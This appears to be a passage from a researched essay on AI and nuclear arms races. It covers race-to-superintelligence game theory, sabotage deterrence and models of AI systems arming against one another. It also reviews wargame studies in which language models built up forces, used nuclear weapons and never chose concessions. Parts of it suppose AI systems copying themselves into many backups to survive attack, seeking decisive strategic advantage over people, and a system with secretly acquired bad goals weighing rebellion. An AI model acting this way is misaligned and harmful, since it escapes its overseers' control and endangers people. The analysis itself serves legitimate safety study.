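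The argument is weaker if AI advances very quickly. In Winter-Levy's account, rivals become vulnerable for a period if AI produces a military advantage faster than they can adapt. Building 100,000 interceptors gives a rival years of warning, but a sudden improvement in software for analysing existing satellite images might give none. The leader would still have to test the system, change its war plans and persuade its officials, all of which usually take longer than a technical breakthrough.

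An attacker might also accept partial success. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute between those who think any retaliation would be unbearable and those who see a large difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A government that sees no possible gain from a surprise attack in peacetime might still strike first if it thought war was certain. AI that enabled it to reliably destroy 95% of an enemy's arsenal would make striking first more tempting, though still not safe.

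Technical superiority also doesn't guarantee political control. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet can rarely make it give way on anything it cares about.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case if the lead is a few months or even years and rivals can see what the leader is building. Pimpale's scenario requires a large and lasting lead, cheap mass production and a breakthrough in finding submarines, all at once.

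### How fear alone could restart a buildup

A government may expand its arsenal long before anyone can disarm it. Suppose a country wants to be able to hit its attacker with 50 warheads after a surprise attack, and expects a fifth of its force to survive and get through. It needs 250 warheads. If it comes to fear that AI will reduce that share to a twentieth, it needs 1,000.

Missiles and submarines take years to build, so the country has to act on a forecast, as McNamara did when he ordered Poseidon. If the forecast is wrong, the country will own 1,000 warheads, of which 200 would arrive. Its rival will see the larger force and may want more weapons to destroy it.

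Pimpale expects worried governments to expand their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and threaten each other's satellites and chip factories. Rendall and colleagues add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. Some precautions, such as giving junior commanders authority to launch because a cyberattack might cut them off from their leaders, would also increase the risk of accidents.

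The Modern War Institute essay suggests that doubt about the nuclear balance might encourage both sides to build more weapons while also making each less willing to strike first. This seems plausible, because a government that builds weapons as a precaution has to plan for the worst case, but it would need to be sure a disarming strike would succeed before launching one.

A frightened country can limit the buildup by putting more of its warheads on submarines. Pimpale suggests treaties that limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but doubts that the leading country would have any reason to sign.

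### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want the United States to race China to build artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. They often compare this effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind such a race are also the best reasons to avoid it.

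Those who favour racing to build superintelligence assume it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this could happen only if military power jumped very quickly and the AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. But a rival that expected such an advantage would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, hoping to keep the war limited. If it could steal the technology instead, the United States would lose its lead.

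They also warn that an AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and that if the makers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.

Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. These are their illustrative payoffs for one of the two countries:

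| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the other country will hold back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above 1/9, so it requires only a little trust. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 2.5 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above two-thirds.

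Supporters of racing rank the outcomes differently. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes a race, represents the pro-racing view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The two camps disagree mainly about whether winning would be good for the winner, and Katzke and Futerman's list of dangers is a strong reason to doubt that it would be.

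Their argument about war depends on a lead in AI giving a decisive advantage. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, a rival with nuclear-armed submarines at sea has no need to attack a data centre, though it might do so anyway if its leaders believed the more alarming forecasts.

### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that this fear could produce a kind of deterrence. As IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains, they expect great powers to stop any rival from building superintelligence alone, first through cyberattacks on its data centres and, if necessary, by bombing them. Each country would know that its project would probably fail, so none would try to race ahead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutually assured destruction.

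The analogy has a serious weakness. A country threatening nuclear retaliation can wait until warheads have landed, when there is no doubt that it has been attacked, but a country threatening sabotage has to decide when a rival's AI project has become too dangerous and act before it succeeds. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. The Modern War Institute essay warns that there may be no equivalent for superintelligence. A government that acts too early risks a war over an ordinary computing project, and sabotage that comes too late may achieve nothing.

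Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be effective enough, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They acknowledge that a government might take the risk if it could see AI systems rapidly improving themselves. The critics they cite include Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who think mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work.

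Even temporary sabotage can be useful. If the leader is only seven months ahead, a delay of a few months could remove most of the lead. But a rival that builds more data centres, or copies its models to more places, gives the saboteur more to attack, so threatening sabotage would not let either side stop at a fixed level of effort. Sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for missile submarines, which can deter a rival however many data centres it builds.

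### A race without a second strike

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist David Tan (2026) models what might happen if the loser of an AI race could not retaliate. In the model, first circulated in December 2025, two countries decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the thinking people can.

Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability *π*. If it is safe, the AGI is worth *V*, of which the loser receives a share *S*. If it is unsafe, both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. The expected payoffs are:

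leader = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. The country prefers to lead when *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't attack avoids the catastrophe. A first strike is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is now the chance of disarming the rival.

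Suppose *I* is 10, *π* is one-half and the loser gets nothing.

| Cost of catastrophe to each side | Prize needed to deploy AGI first | Prize needed to launch a nuclear first strike |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |

If the prize is worth 100 and the catastrophe is a loss of 100, deploying AGI has an expected value of −10. A country would still deploy it, because following has an expected value of −50. Tan calls the range of prize values where this happens the "suicide region", which widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

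Tan's result depends largely on the assumption that the race is already under way, so the follower believes its rival will deploy anyway. If both countries wait, neither suffers the catastrophe, and each gets zero instead of −10. Suppose a country thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will deploy if it waits. In the same example, it should go first only if *q* is above 20%, or above 92% if the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000. A catastrophe that large therefore discourages deployment unless the country is almost certain that its rival will go ahead.

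Tan also assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely, so *S* is close to zero. If the loser kept enough submarines to protect its independence, it could probably hold on to much more. With *S* at 0.4, the prize needed to justify deploying first rises from 20 to 100. At 0.5 or above, neither country gains by going first, because following is at least as good and costs nothing.

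## Rivalry among AI systems: would military advantage level off?

This section considers a hypothetical rivalry in which several AI systems, or groups of them, control factories, power plants and weapons, and arm against one another. No AI system today commands an economy or an army of its own, so the analysis rests on simple models, guesses about future technology and a few experiments with games. McNamara's argument for stopping the buildup depended on the Soviet Union having a limited number of cities and leaders who presumably could not bear to lose them, but neither condition necessarily holds for an AI system.

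### What would count as unacceptable damage?

An AI model is a large file of numbers that runs on computer chips, and anyone who controls the file can copy it. If a system keeps 50 backups in different places, and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A threat to wipe out the system would therefore not be very believable.

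A backup can't do anything without hardware to run on, though. If a system's choices consistently favour having more factories, more running copies or more of whatever it makes, a rival can threaten those things. It could attack data centres, the plants that make their chips, and the power stations that supply them. An attack on the power supply would stop a data centre at once, while an attack on the chip plants would leave existing computers running but prevent the system from adding more.

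The list of targets is finite, and parts of it may be short. Advanced chip plants are few and very expensive, so the damage curve for chips could flatten after a handful of warheads, even sooner than it did for Soviet industry. Power is harder to cut off, especially if it comes from solar panels spread over a large area.

Fast growth makes the damage harder to judge. An economy that doubles every year can replace a loss of half its industry in one year, 90% in 3.3 years and 99% in 6.6 years, if the surviving part keeps growing at the same rate. McNamara's later standard for destroying the Soviet Union was the loss of half its industry, which would set such an economy back by a year.

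But if a rival of the same size also doubles every year and loses nothing, the damaged system will remain half its rival's size for as long as both keep growing. A system that cared only about its own output might consider the loss minor, but one that feared its rival would consider it disastrous. The amount of damage needed to deter a system could therefore depend on what its rival has, whereas in McNamara's calculation it did not.

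Copying also makes an AI system's ability to retaliate more secure, which favours saturation. An attacker might hope to paralyse a human government by killing its leaders or cutting them off from their forces. A system that can run in a hundred places is much harder to paralyse, as long as some copies keep control of surviving weapons.

### Three paths for arms spending

Suppose an AI system's output starts at 100 units a year and doubles annually. If it needs a fixed 10 units of arms a year to be secure, arms take up 10% of its output at first, 5% a year later, and about 0.01% after ten years.

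If security depends only on relative strength, the share of resources going to arms need not fall as rivals grow richer. In Hirshleifer's model, two equal rivals fighting over everything they produce each put half their resources into arms, regardless of their wealth.

The number of targets could also grow with the economy. Suppose a system aims to be able to destroy half of its rival's industry. If the rival grows by building more plants of the same size, the number of targets doubles every year, and so do the arms needed to destroy half of them. Returns still flatten in any given year, but the level of arms at which they flatten keeps rising.

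| Year | Output | Left after arms: fixed need | Left after arms: relative strength | Left after arms: targets double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| 1 | 200 | 190 | 100 | 180 |
| 2 | 400 | 390 | 200 | 360 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 102,390 | 51,200 | 92,160 |

The last column assumes that a weapon always costs the same and that the rival does nothing to protect itself. The arms share would fall if weapons became cheaper or the rival enlarged its existing plants instead of building new ones, and it would rise if the rival split its industry into many small sites. If the arms requirement tripled each time output doubled, it would rise from 10% of output to 15%, then 22.5%, and by the sixth year it would exceed total output, so the system would have to give up the ability to destroy half of its rival's industry.

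Suppose people need 50 units a year. In every column of the table, at least that much is left over, and after a few years far more. But new factories also have to come out of the remainder, and nothing guarantees that the AI systems would give any of it to people.

In a contest for relative strength, a rival that gives resources to people lowers its chance of winning, and the same gift lowers it most at the start. In year three, each of two equal rivals would have an output of 800 and spend 400 on arms. If one gave 50 of its 400 to people instead, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 46.7%, assuming that chances are proportional to arms. In year ten, giving the same 50 units would lower its chance only to 49.98%.

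Taking the money from investment instead of arms could do more harm in the long run. If a system reinvests 90% as much as its rival, and so grows 1.9-fold a year while the rival doubles, it will be 60% of the rival's size after ten years. People might also need resources that don't grow with the economy, such as farmland. An AI economy rich enough to feed everyone with a tiny share of its output could still cover the fields with solar panels because its rival was doing so.

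### Why an advantage might keep growing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow "complete world domination". If such a lead is possible, returns to military strength eventually level off, since a system that dominates everyone has little to gain from more strength, but they may rise steeply before that point. A system just short of such a lead has a strong reason to spend more on its military, and so do the rivals it would dominate.

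Computing power makes it hard to stop at a safe distance from that threshold because, unlike a battleship, it has both economic and military uses. A data centre that designs factories one day could search for flaws in a rival's software or direct a fleet of drones the next. A system could decide that it had enough weapons and still become more threatening every year as its economy grew. Its rivals would then have to respond to its whole economy, which would be much harder to match than its arsenal.

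Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published several papers on how fast that economy could grow. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, then robots to replace those workers, and finally nanotechnology to let machines build things at a very small scale. The amount of physical labour could eventually double in days.

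Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, asks whether a leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without attacking anyone. Under ordinary exponential growth, a lead of 3 to 2 stays 3 to 2. Davidson thinks that growth could become faster than exponential once AI can do all human work, because output could then buy more labour, which would produce more output. He illustrates this with the formula

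*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed. Larger economies grow faster. With *k* at 0.001, starting sizes of 60 and 40 give these results:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula can't hold for long, since it makes the larger economy infinite before the end of year 17. But even a few years of such growth would turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one.

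Davidson considers several objections. One is that economies that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so a leader would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow everyone else, and the United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (The arithmetic works if the ratio of American to foreign output rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3.) Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Cutting off trade might temporarily reduce output to a third, but a fast-growing economy would soon make up the loss.

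Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Laggards can copy what the leader had to invent. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, so an American system might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying.

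A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that secrets would leak far less once AI systems replaced human researchers. With a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small country might then outgrow the rest unless others attacked or embargoed it. This argument applies more strongly to rival AI systems than to countries, since the systems might have no human staff to bribe. But they would still have to sell or use their inventions where a rival could take one apart. RAND describes the same disagreement between those who expect rivals to catch up by investing and imitating and those who think an early leader could entrench itself permanently.

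Another objection is that countries might refuse to form a winning coalition because they foresee that it could split later. If 51 of 100 equal economies band together and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a single country could avoid this problem because its government would prevent a split. A group of AI systems might have no such government, though copies of one system might trust each other more than allied countries do.

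A single company is perhaps the closest of Davidson's cases to an independent group of AI systems. He supposes that the company has a monopoly on the best AI but only $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else within nine months, it would have to double its capital every month. Davidson originally thought this unlikely because he expected physical capital to double about once a year at first. He later wrote that a further burst of progress in AI software would make faster doubling more plausible.

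Growth on Earth must eventually end, but space could prolong the contest. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so an economy using all the sunlight that arrives here could still double about 30 times by capturing the rest. Davidson suggests that a leader might use a temporary lead to claim most of the solar system and so make its lead permanent. That possibility would give every rival a reason to arm early, before claims in space were settled.

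These papers work out what could happen if certain assumptions hold. According to the forum introduction to Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, similar work by the researcher Damon Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

### Why it might level off

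If both sides invest heavily, the advantage could eventually shift to defence, a pattern called offensive-then-defensive scaling. For example, each side might have enough robots to guard every data centre. But defence catches up only if the number of robots grows faster than the number of data centres. If both double, each data centre has the same number of defenders as before.

Distance might protect rivals better. Suppose only a tenth of an attacking force survives a long journey, and the chance of winning depends on the square of the ratio between the forces that meet (the contest function with *m* equal to 2). Between equal rivals, the attacker's chance falls from 50% to about 1%. Adding 1% to the attacking force would raise that chance by half a percentage point if the rivals were neighbours, but by only 0.02 points at long range, so both sides would have much less reason to buy arms.

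Distance does little to protect a defender on Earth, because a missile can cross an ocean in half an hour and a cyberattack is no weaker from far away. It could matter more between planets, where a defender might see an attack coming months ahead. Even there, a rival with ten times the resources would have even odds of winning, so distance would not protect a system that had fallen far behind.

Some AI systems might also have modest aims. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training systems to treat money, computing power and other resources as having diminishing value. Such a system would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, even though the gamble pays $50 on average. The proposal is meant for relations between AI systems and people. A system that had secretly acquired bad goals might accept a modest payment instead of gambling on a rebellion. By contrast, a system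 indifferent to risk, with a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would cooperate only if offered more than half of it.

The same reasoning applies to war between AI systems. Suppose two systems each hold 50 units, and the winner of a war would take all 100. A system that is indifferent to risk gains from attacking if its chance of winning is above 50%. If the value a system places on resources is proportional to their square root, the chance must be above about 71%, because √50 is about 71% of √100. If the war would destroy a fifth of the total, the thresholds rise to 62.5% and about 79%.

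Forethought acknowledges that the argument fails for AI systems powerful enough to be almost certain of success. A system with a 95% chance of victory would attack in any of these examples. Even a system content with 50 units would have to protect them from a rival that wanted everything, and might need to arm as heavily as that rival. Over time, systems that always wanted more would probably come to control more, because the others would stop expanding. Diminishing value would limit an arms race only if it applied to most of the powerful systems and they could tell that it applied to the others too.

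Arms agreements could help even rivals with unlimited aims. If two systems each have 100 units of resources and spend 50 on arms, both could cut their spending to 10 without changing the odds, and each would gain 40 units for other purposes. But if one cheated by secretly raising its spending to 60 while the other stayed at 10, its chance of winning would be 86% under the simplest contest function.

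AI systems may be able to build trust in ways that governments can't, such as by letting an inspector read their code or by running a jointly designed program that enforces the bargain. Davidson mentions AI-enabled commitments as one way for coalition members to promise not to turn on each other. But a rival would need to know that the code it inspected was running on every machine, including any it didn't know about, and what that code would do in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method yet exists for verifying that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

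Inspectors would also have to work quickly. A cheat could build a dangerous force in months if output doubled every year, or in days if it doubled every week. Switching a data centre from commercial to military use might take only a change of software.

Fast growth favours continued arming, because a rival that falls a few doublings behind may never catch up and agreements have little time to work. Levelling off is more plausible among rivals that have no room left to grow, or that are far apart and can reliably retaliate. The early period would be the dangerous one for people, because their needs would still be a large share of what the rivals produce.

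### Language models in simulated rivalries

Researchers have tested language models by putting them in charge of imaginary countries. The first well-known study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight countries over 14 days, with one model playing all eight in each game. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Each model played ten games from each of three starting scenarios: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. Every simulated day, the model chose each country's actions from 27 options, which ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack.

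Military capacity rose steadily for every model in every scenario, even though the models could disarm and the game rewarded disarmament with greater political stability and international appeal. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models equated military spending with security. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons in these games. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions, and the version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7%.

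All these models are now several generations old, and the results were sensitive to small changes. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful scenario with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they added fewer than 50 words asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score, which weights each action by severity, fell by 57%. Making the model's output less random reduced the score by up to 48%. They did not report military capacity separately, so it is unclear whether the added words would also have stopped the buildup.

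Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested more recent models in much longer games. (He is not the Keith Payne who criticised McNamara's method.) GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear superpowers through 21 crises, over 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

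At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline and won 75% of its games with one. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned lesser attacks or threats by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

The models in Payne's games fought with the arsenals the scenario gave them, so the results concern how weapons are used, not how many to buy. But they do bear on the value of a larger arsenal, because GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games despite having 57% of the combined nuclear strength. It lost because its opponents had learned that it would hold back. Nuclear threats also rarely worked, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

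League and Dawson (2026) got a very different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* In their game, two nuclear-armed countries had a border dispute, and the models set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one country, Red, additional tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, this time without even a nuclear demonstration. The models used nuclear weapons only when Red was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

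In these runs, the goal mattered much more than the extra weapons. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they can't tell whether their results differed from Payne's because of the missing goals or the free choice of moves.

A real rivalry might involve more than two AI systems. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini play a game in which each player repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing. The players knew how the outcomes ranked, from best to worst: attacking while the other did nothing, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. The models played 80 games of each type.

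| Version of the game | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, known to last ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |

Exchanging messages reduced war even though nothing forced the players to keep their promises, which is mildly encouraging for agreements between AI systems. But the game ended as soon as anyone attacked, so the victim could never retaliate. If victims had had a second-strike capability, attacking a passive opponent would no longer have been the best outcome. Chupilkin also warns against treating the results as predictions about real states.

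In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played 54 matches of a two-player strategy game on a small grid. They built mines, tanks and missile silos and could negotiate at any time. In matches under the current rules, one side won by nuclear launch 78% of the time, and the players almost never completed a peace deal.

To launch, a player needed 25 units of uranium, a silo and the location of the enemy base. A launch won the match unless the enemy also launched on the same turn. Military returns were therefore almost nil until the twenty-fifth unit, which made a winning launch possible, and a second bomb was useless. Ricci attributes the one-sided launches largely to the rules rather than to the models failing to understand deterrence.

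*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with direct questions rather than a game. The questions were based on 151 scenarios written by experts, and each model answered them five times. When asked whether a country without nuclear weapons should pursue them, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. When asked whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement, the Chinese model GLM declined in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, while the Chinese model ERNIE agreed in 59%.

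Those refusals may be less hostile than they look. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the listed options in a small follow-up, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Answers also changed when questions were repeated. On questions about escalation in a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the prompts. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

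### Why games are weak evidence about real weapons

The value of an extra missile depends on silos, submarines, interceptors and factories in the real world, but on the designer's rules in a game. Rivera and colleagues gave countries one more point of military capacity each time they chose to build up, however many points they already had. No model could have discovered that its thousandth missile was less effective than its first, because the rules didn't make it so. The steady rise in military capacity therefore shows that the models kept choosing to arm, but not whether arming had stopped being useful.

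Using another AI to determine the outcomes does not solve this problem. Matlin (2026) points out in *Position* that in open-ended wargames, a language model can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. If the model describes a surprise attack as successful, the attack succeeds in the game, even if the missiles could not have hit their targets.

The games are somewhat better evidence about how AI systems might behave, which matters because a rival that arms without regard to returns would be dangerous even after those returns level off. But the results changed with the goal, the deadline, the language and a few dozen words of instructions. A system that had controlled real factories for years, with its own goals and much to lose, might behave differently from all of these players.

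A more useful experiment would give models a budget, a damage curve like McNamara's and other things to buy, and record when they stopped buying warheads. Repeating it with a rival that could destroy silos would show whether they adjusted their purchases when the curve moved. This would test whether AI systems recognise saturation. Saturation between real AI rivals would still depend on the weapons they could build.
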